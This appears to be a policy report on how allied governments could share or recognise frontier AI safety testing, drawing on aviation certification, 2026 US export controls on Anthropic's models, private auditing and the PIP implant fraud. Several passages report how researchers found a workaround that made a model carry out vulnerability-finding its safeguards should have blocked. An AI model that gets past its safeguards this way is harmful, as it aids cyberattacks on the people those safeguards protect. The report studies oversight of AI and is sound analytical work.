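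If the FAA wants to read a test report itself, it must give a reason in the plan and get its management's approval. The reason is normally a new issue that calls for judgment, or an accident involving a similar design. EASA is supposed to challenge any item that isn't of a permitted kind. It also checks that everything the FAA has left off the plan meets the American rules.

When the FAA has finished, it tells EASA in writing. EASA certifies that the airliner meets the American requirements, and the FAA issues its own type certificate.

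Most approvals are for something much smaller than a new airliner, and for these the procedures have two quicker routes.

| Route | Typical cases | What the second authority does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, many repairs, equipment built to a common standard | Nothing: the home approval counts as its own | None needed |
| Streamlined validation | New propellers and piston engines without unusual features; Basic changes that require a new or revised certificate | Issues its own certificate without a technical review | 20 working days for a new type certificate, 15 for a change |
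| Technical validation | New airliners; changes that involve new technology or a special condition | Examines the points in its work plan, then issues its own certificate | No overall limit |

The agencies must record how many projects of each class they receive and how long each approval takes. For Non-Basic projects they also record the hours they spend, and for new aircraft the hours they fly. A joint board reviews these figures every year. The procedures define the measurements but don't include any results, which makes it harder to tell whether the second authority does as little work as it should.

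### How the agencies came to trust each other

The FAA signs agreements of this kind only with countries that already make aircraft, according to an FAA explanation quoted in *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts* by ARSA, the repair industry's trade association. The two sides must also find that their certification systems are compatible. The FAA and EASA then extended recognition gradually. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) reports that Revision 6 extended acceptance to all repair designs, removed the last limits on accepting standard equipment, and created the quicker route for piston engines and propellers. The agencies left six months between signing and applying it so they could train their staff.

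Trust of this kind does not pass automatically to a third country. Britain had taken part in the European system since 2003, but after it left the EU its regulator, the CAA, needed its own procedures with the FAA, which again rest on a finding that the two systems are compatible. The ten members of the Network would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair. Two countries without frontier developers have nothing of each other's to recognise, so if three of the ten had such developers, 24 agreements would be enough.

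The checks continue after approval. Each agency accepts some designs without review. Once a year it gets a list of these from the other agency, picks some cases and asks for the data behind them. It also audits a sample of the streamlined approvals. The results can change staff training or the list of safety concerns, but an agency may not use them to reopen an approval, and so make the manufacturer argue its case again, unless they reveal a danger or a breach of the environmental rules.

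The agencies must also warn each other about significant changes to their laws, organisation, key staff and use of outside inspectors, because any of these could make an earlier judgment of compatibility out of date. When two project managers cannot agree, the dispute goes up through their superiors to the joint board. If they disagree about what a rule means, the agency that wrote the rule decides.

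Recognition largely excludes some matters. When an aircraft needs new noise tests, the second authority normally reviews the test plan, sends someone to watch the tests and approves the report. EASA still does its own checks on most of the data that American manufacturers supply for training flight crews and mechanics. The agencies deal case by case with aircraft that have only a restricted certificate for special purposes. Each agency also keeps its legal responsibility for safety and its right to see design information.

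One objection to mutual recognition is that a home authority may be too lenient with its own industry. The FAA and EASA each let approved people in private companies make some of the findings, and each recognises the other's system for doing so. An American approval of a European aircraft may therefore rest partly on the judgment of the manufacturer's own engineers. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that if the home authority misses a fault, its partners may well miss it too.

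Reciprocity offers some protection against careless certification. The United States and the EU both build airliners, and each needs the other's approval to sell them in the other's market, so a reputation for carelessness would hurt either side. AI lacks this balance because the leading models among the allies are overwhelmingly American. The other allies would mostly be accepting American certificates and would have few of their own to withhold.

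### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan to adapt this approach to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organisation would set minimum standards for national regulators and check whether each country applied them. The regulators would still license and inspect companies, though small countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. The proposal is partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits how well states apply them.

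Under the plan, countries would have to license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computing, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The plan suggests a training threshold of 10^24 operations (South Korea's is a hundred times higher). These data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company.

Certified countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. The plan suggests making these bans a condition of certification. Most international agreements are hard to enforce because a government has to choose to punish an offender. Under this plan, the bans would already be law, so a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. An acknowledged weakness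 is that if a large market left, others might follow.

The plan protects secrets by leaving inspections to domestic regulators, which Trager and colleagues call a "firewall" between a company's methods and the international staff. The firewall has gaps because a good standard may depend on secret knowledge. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that the method exists. The plan would let a state recommend a standard without giving its reasons, as intelligence services sometimes withhold their sources from nuclear inspectors. Other governments would probably find such a recommendation less persuasive.

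Trager and colleagues argue that such systems work, pointing out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments agreed to create the aviation organisation, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. This is weak support for certification in particular, because engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved enormously over those 75 years and would have prevented many accidents under almost any system of rules.

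The plan was meant for the whole world, but it includes a version for allies. A "club" of aligned states could set its own standards, perhaps stricter than the global ones. It could start sooner, and its members would be more willing to share information and, where they could not, to trust each other's judgment. Countries outside the club would have less reason to respect its rules. The Network might have grown into such a club, but it has no power to certify anyone.

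### An American review for allies to accept

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) starts from a national regulator. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote it in July 2026, after a government order led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser complains that the United States had no trusted way to test the security concern behind the order, and no remedy between doing nothing and a shutdown.

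Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency with the government's existing testing centre, CAISI, as its technical core. The agency would spend 30 days reviewing each frontier model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an urgent threat, it could review a model in 72 hours and order temporary restrictions, but would then have to issue a full written decision within 30 days. Three days is too short for a new evaluation, so the agency would use its earlier results on the model to check one specific claim, such as a reported way around the safeguards.

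The remedy would depend on the problem. A narrow flaw might require a patch and monitoring, and a moderate one might mean limits on who could use the model. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

Allies would then recognise these reviews. Rasser thinks this would suit them because they already depend on American models, and most of their institutes lack the access, computing power and security-cleared staff to examine those models. Recognition would also spare their companies a separate review in each country. Rasser would begin with the Network's members and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The allies would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree common test standards, and eventually align their export controls.

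It is questionable whether allies should recognise American reviews before agreeing on test standards. The FAA and EASA had each published standards and found each other's systems compatible before they accepted each other's approvals. Without agreed standards, an ally would be relying on the reviewer's judgment alone. That might be reasonable for a narrow finding that the ally could quickly reproduce, such as whether a particular trick gets past a model's safeguards. Accepting a general conclusion that the model was safe enough would be riskier.

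Allies might also doubt the reviewer. The centre has about 30 staff, and its leaders serve at the pleasure of the commerce secretary. Rasser concedes that it could not do this job today, and estimates that its British counterpart spends roughly ten times as much. The proposed law would give the agency fixed leadership terms and protected funding. But the centre's present duties include promoting American dominance in standards, and an ally would want to know whether the new agency would inherit that duty.

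More modest proposals would share parts of the work. Belfield suggests that the AI institutes could specialise, with one studying, say, the internal workings of models and another their biological risks. This would save a lot of scarce expertise, but only if each institute was willing to rely on the others outside its own field. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for technical protocols like those of the standards body ISO, proposes a machine-readable label that would accompany an AI system across borders and report its bias, energy use and training data origins in a common format. The label could reduce duplicated paperwork, but it would not show whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

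The US and the EU have also committed to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity as part of their trade framework, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. An agreement could give them practice in recognising each other's digital tests, but they still have to negotiate it.

### What an AI agreement would still need

No member of the Network yet issues anything like a type certificate for frontier models, in which a government finds that a model meets published requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries are converging on laws about safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they manage risks. Three American states had passed such laws by August 2026, according to ARI (2026). These frameworks are the developers' own accounts, so they don't provide a government finding that an ally could use.

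The federal government holds models back, but Conner pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that it had not published its framework for doing so. An ally cannot compare an American clearance with its own standard if it doesn't know what the model had to pass. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's rules. The European Commission has powers over developers, but it does not certify frontier models before release either.

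Allies could start by recognising each other's test findings, while leaving each government to decide what those findings mean. If a British report found that a model had completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts, the Japanese institute might not need to run the same test, even if Japan took a stricter view of the risk. EASA does something similar when it checks an aircraft against American rules.

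Even then, the institutes would need agreed methods, because different methods can produce different results for the same model. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a tester that allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while a tester that allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that unstandardised methods make safety evidence hard to verify or reproduce. The Network's guide for third-party evaluators should help, but UK AISI reports that its members and the AI industry have left basic questions open, including whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

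Aircraft certification suggests that governments can recognise each other's tests even if their methods differ. The FAA and EASA publish lists of the differences between their rules that would require changes to the design, manuals or tests. AI institutes could similarly publish how many attempts they allow, which tools they supply and whether they switch safeguards off. Each institute could then run only the tests that a partner's method does not cover.

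They would also need to know that the partner is competent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, measures cross-border cooperation partly by whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement. Such arrangements help governments trust foreign laboratories in many industries. But membership is weak evidence that a laboratory can draw out everything a frontier model can do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

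The hardest missing rule to write may be the one for models that change after approval. Aviation authorities sort changes by their likely effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects safety, and the second authority accepts it without an application. A major change may need a technical review. An AI agreement could try something similar, treating a correction to the user interface as minor and a newly trained model as major.

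Most model updates would be neither clearly minor nor clearly major, so testers would struggle to classify them. Engineers can calculate how a heavier seat will affect an aircraft's balance, but nobody can yet reliably predict whether another round of training will make a model more likely to help with a cyberattack. An institute may therefore have to repeat the tests to find out whether a change was minor. A new tool or a weaker filter can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

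Aviation's deadlines would also be long for AI. If a developer replaces a model after five months, twenty working days is almost a fifth of the model's life. An AI agreement would probably need a short set of automated tests for every update, and a full review only when the results changed by more than an agreed amount. The developer would also have to tell the home institute about every update, including those it considered too small to matter.

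## The case for testing at home first: American controls on frontier models in 2026

In aviation, the home authority reviews a design first, but its partners keep the right to see it. Advocates of testing AI models at home first would give allies no such right. The home government would decide which allies get the model or the test results, and when. In practice that would usually mean the US government, since the leading developers among the allied countries are mostly American. The Trump administration took this approach twice in 2026, with an export order in June and a request in September.

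### Why the home government might go first

The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, a senior official told Politico, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A model that can find flaws in software helps whoever has it first. If the American government has it first, it can find and repair flaws in its own networks before anyone else has a tool that could break in. This is a good reason to delay a public release, but a weaker reason to keep a model from an allied test institute, which runs the model under controlled conditions and does not release it.

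The home government may also know things that it cannot put into a shared test. An intelligence agency that knows which power companies a foreign service has already entered can check whether a new model would help with those attacks. The American review probably draws on such knowledge, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists national security agencies among the bodies the company worked with that spring. But Britain has intelligence services too, and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that their heads had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI against infrastructure. Secret knowledge is a reason for each government to run some tests of its own, but not a reason for any one of them to go first.

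Jurisdiction is another argument for testing at home first. The official told Politico that the United States should go first "because they're American companies". Washington can order an American company to stop, while UK AISI can only advise it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Trump has objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

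The need to repair networks justifies a head start of perhaps a few weeks, and jurisdiction justifies letting the United States decide whether a company may release its model. Neither justifies letting it decide what an ally may learn about a model that the ally's own hospitals and banks will soon face.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Allied access was already unequal in April, when Anthropic was giving its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. UK AISI had access and published an evaluation that month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing a Mythos model only in September, after months of talks. By July the Chinese model Kimi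 K3 had also finished the 32-step attack once, so access to an American model may put its holders ahead for only about three months.

On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. The American government and UK AISI had both tried to break the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said that neither it nor the outside testers had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour (Quartz, 2026). A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the release.

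Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and made no exception for allies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

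The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the trick made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full abilities. Anthropic replied that the trick exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company had an incentive to play down the problem, and Amazon has not discussed the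 details publicly.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter granting this permission. The approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so allied partners still had to wait. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

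Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company reported that the American testing centre had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It also promised the American government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. The announcement did not offer the same to allied governments.

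The events of June give some support to the case for testing at home first, because no other ally could have taken a leading model out of use worldwide within hours. But the American government had already tested Fable 5, and apparently cleared it, three days before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, complained in the trade publication CyberScoop of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

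### Is using a model an export?

American export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is legally treated as having exported it to that person's country. A chip maker may therefore need a licence to show a design to its own Chinese engineer. In Lutnick's letter, the Commerce Department extended this idea to the use of an AI model for the first time.

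The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company at once and requires no public consultation. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first allows the department to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows it to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

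The order reaches ordinary users only if sending a prompt and reading the answer counts as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the government's likely argument, which relies on distillation. Someone who asks a model enough questions can train another model on its answers, so access would gradually give the technology away. Anthropic itself has often complained about distillation by Chinese laboratories.

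The objection is that users never receive the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that a theoretical chance to see technology is not a release, and it concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The rules also exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, although a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

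The government has a better argument for controlling particular answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer containing instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter named the two models, not a class of answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers might help someone build. The weights fit the law most easily, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, and the company might need some of those employees to repair the fault.

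Another problem was that the rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, yet the order applied to users in Canada and Britain as much as to users in China. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, and in late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

Allied institutes usually test American models through remote access, so it matters to them whether that access counts as an export. If it does, the Commerce Department can require a licence whenever a foreign institute wants to test an American model, and can refuse to grant one. Otherwise, the US government needs a new law or the companies' cooperation to restrict access.

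### The September request and its reversal

In September, a request was enough to restrict access to a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month but offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. UK AISI did not get it before the launch. According to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. Anthropic gave no reason, but wrote that it was working with the American government to give more partners access at home and abroad.

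*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the following day.

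The American official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, the policy had previously allowed British testing. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release around the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. Butcher and Kommersant both link Anthropic's decision to the White House's request. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, so either the White House had already made the request by then or Anthropic withheld the model before anyone asked it to.

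A request like this restricts an allied institute less when the model is going on general sale. UK AISI could use Opus 5.5 from launch day like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence them. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so the institute could not study it at all.

On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher writes that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The president's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The public learned of both the request and its reversal through newspapers, so allies have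 little to rely on if a similar dispute arises.

UK AISI has tested at least one model released since then. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and, unlike the builders of the 32-step range, had planted no route for an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help. OpenAI had released the model in November, and it is not clear whether testing began before the release.

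It is also unclear whether the institute tested Anthropic's next models, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. By then, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos.

| Model | Released | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Published an evaluation that month | No access reported |
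| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested it before launch | Began testing in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access before launch | No access as of September |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear | Unclear |

### The American tester

If allies have to wait for an American review, they have a stake in its quality. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, puts UK AISI's technical experts at over a hundred, more than three times the American centre's whole staff. These figures understate what the American government could do, because it has other testers, including its intelligence agencies. But they suggest Washington would be asking UK AISI to wait for a smaller and less well-equipped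 civilian institute.

CAISSI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A tester with the president's attention can get a company to act quickly, but allies reading its reports have to wonder whether any findings were removed.

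Allies may currently have no report to read. The centre worked with UK AISI on the Kimi K3 assessment in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its findings. It may still share results with allies privately, although the Network's founding statement doesn't require it to. Testing at home first is tolerable for allies because they are offered the results later, and that offer is weaker if the centre neither publishes its findings nor has to share them.

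### What allies lose by waiting

Waiting leaves allies exposed because they run much the same software as the Americans. The British cybersecurity agency responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations that they must reassess their resilience now. It could give that warning because a British institute had tested the model. A government without its own results would learn of such a danger from the press or from an attack.

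One reply is that an American head start also protects allies. When an American company uses a new model to find and repair a flaw in its operating system, customers in Oslo and Seoul get the repair too. That is true of commercial software, but American testers will not find the weak points in systems a British hospital has built for itself.

Allies may also miss the period when their findings are most useful. Before launch, a developer can still change its safeguards, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that UK AISI's earlier tests had led Anthropic to do so. Commercial pressure makes it unlikely that allies would get a turn between the American review and release. Anthropic released its Fable models 84 and then 69 days apart. If the American and allied reviews each took 30 days, one after the other, the developer would spend most of that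 interval waiting. Testing at the same time, as aviation authorities often do, would avoid the added delay, but the American government would have to give up its head start.

A second tester also catches things the first one misses. If two institutes each have a 60% chance of finding a given weakness and work independently, both will miss it 16% of the time, compared with 40% for one working alone. Real institutes share methods, so the gain is smaller, but another tester can still matter. In the June episode, Amazon's researchers found a way past safeguards that two governments had already tried to break.

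The government's treatment of Anthropic, as well as CAISSI's new reporting line, raises fears of political interference. Before the June order, Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over limits on how the armed forces could use its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Rasser notes that some would call the order retaliation, but thinks the government needed a proper process even if its technical case was sound. An ally cannot easily tell whether such an order is based on a security finding or a grudge when the letter announcing it gives no details.

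Supporters of testing at home first could answer that this is an argument for a better American tester, with secure funding and published rules, and that foreign testers also have political interests. The British government, for example, wants to lead the world in AI safety, and its institute needs developers' goodwill. Supporters could add that the October reversal shows an ally can regain access by asking. But Britain could offer an institute that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers more capable overall than its American counterpart. Most of the Network's members, including Kenya, have nothing similar to bargain with.

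Allies can also require companies to submit their models for independent testing. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI, argues that governments should do so because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The European Union already has the power to demand access to models sold in its market. If the United States forbade a company to give a model to foreigners while the EU required access to it, the company could not obey both, and would probably keep the model out of Europe. European officials would then be unable to use or test the model, although criminals might still get hold of it elsewhere.

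## The case for accredited private testers: medical devices

Governments can also leave the testing to accredited private organisations and supervise them, withdrawing accreditation from any that do poor work. A tester accredited in ten countries could examine a model once and give all ten the same report. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already use this approach for medical devices, accepting a single audit of a manufacturer.

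The main attraction of private testers is capacity. A public institute can hire only as fast as its budget allows, and CAISSI's is small. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of a policy memo, puts the running costs of a much larger American centre at $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Private testers could grow without waiting for a legislature to approve funding, because developers would pay for each test. They could also offer salaries closer to those at the developers, which compete for the same people. A firm that studied only biological risks might test every leading developer's models and gain experience that a general institute would struggle to match, though it would have to keep each client's secrets from the others.

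*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the audit research body AVERI, makes the fullest version of this case. It proposes that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, so that the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments having enough expertise. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the hackers they hire to test their defences. The AI auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and their findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed.

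Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

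### What developers and governments have promised

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX committed to outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed for them in December.

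| Layer of control | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
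| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* shows that the minimum standards apply to the companies' internal controls, not to the auditors. The published terms do not provide for accrediting the auditors.

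Some auditors have complained about this. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the head of an audit firm, calls it a giant loophole. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both auditors would profit from a market reserved for accredited firms, but the argument about undercutting is probably right. A thorough audit takes longer, and a client who only needs to have hired an auditor has little reason to pay for the extra time.

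Developers also know that paying their own examiners looks bad. In September Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and pay nothing that depends on the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the forum's more detailed rules do not cover an evaluator who recently worked for the developer or is waiting for a job offer from it. The rules also cannot stop a developer from using future access to put pressure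 on evaluators, a problem that public institutes share.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, assign an auditor to each audit. The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and collect fees from developers that opted in. Developers would still pay, but an auditor would not lose future work by displeasing a client. The main weakness is that participation would be voluntary, so the developers with most to hide could stay out. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit supervisor modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. The supervisor could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

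Britain has started with the people who assess AI systems. A government roadmap from September 2025 sets out plans for a profession of AI assurance, with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new methods. Certification or registration of individual assessors might follow.

### How a device maker got its certificate

The European Union has relied on private testers for medical devices since the 1990s. Under a directive of 1993, the maker of a high-risk device usually went through these steps, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out:

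1. The maker chose a notified body, signed a contract with it and paid its fees. The body could be in any member state, as long as that state had designated it for the type of work.
2. The body audited the maker's quality system, meaning its written procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection. The audit had to include a visit to the factory, and at least one member of the team needed experience of assessing the technology.
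3. For devices in the highest risk class, the body also examined a dossier on the design. It could ask for further tests before issuing a certificate.
4. The maker put the CE mark on the device and could sell it throughout the EU. No other member state had to approve it again.
5. The body came back periodically to inspect. It was allowed to arrive unannounced and to ask for tests. If the maker no longer met the requirements, the body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the maker put things right.

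This was very convenient for makers, and small states benefited from testers they did not have to employ. But much of the testers' work was checking procedures and documents, which can be in order even when the factory makes a different product from the one they describe.

### The PIP breast implants

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, PIP submitted its design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it 19 days later. These dates come from a 2023 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*).

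The approved design used a silicone gel from one supplier, Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a gel it made itself. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel when they knew auditors were coming. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 inspections between 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

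TÜV could have caught the fraud with arithmetic. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together, and bought no Nusil gel at all. It had deleted its purchases of the other materials from its computer records, but had not falsified the entries for Nusil. TÜV's auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit, and they had checked the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. (In the German case that reached the EU court, by contrast, the judges worked on the basis that TÜV had never inspected business records.)

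TÜV replied that the check was much harder than it sounded. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many materials, separate one type of implant from the rest of PIP's production, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that nobody would do all that without a reason for suspicion, and until late 2009 PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' did. The French judges disagreed, holding that a year with no purchases was an obvious anomaly and that either a surprise visit or a question to Nusil would have exposed the fraud.

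Other governments knew of some of the warning signs. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence noted that American authorities had refused in May 2000 to let PIP sell implants in the United States, and that British authorities had told their German counterparts about ruptures. TÜV answered that nobody had told it of the American refusal. Allies that rely on a shared private tester need a way to pass warnings on to it, or it may not learn of them.

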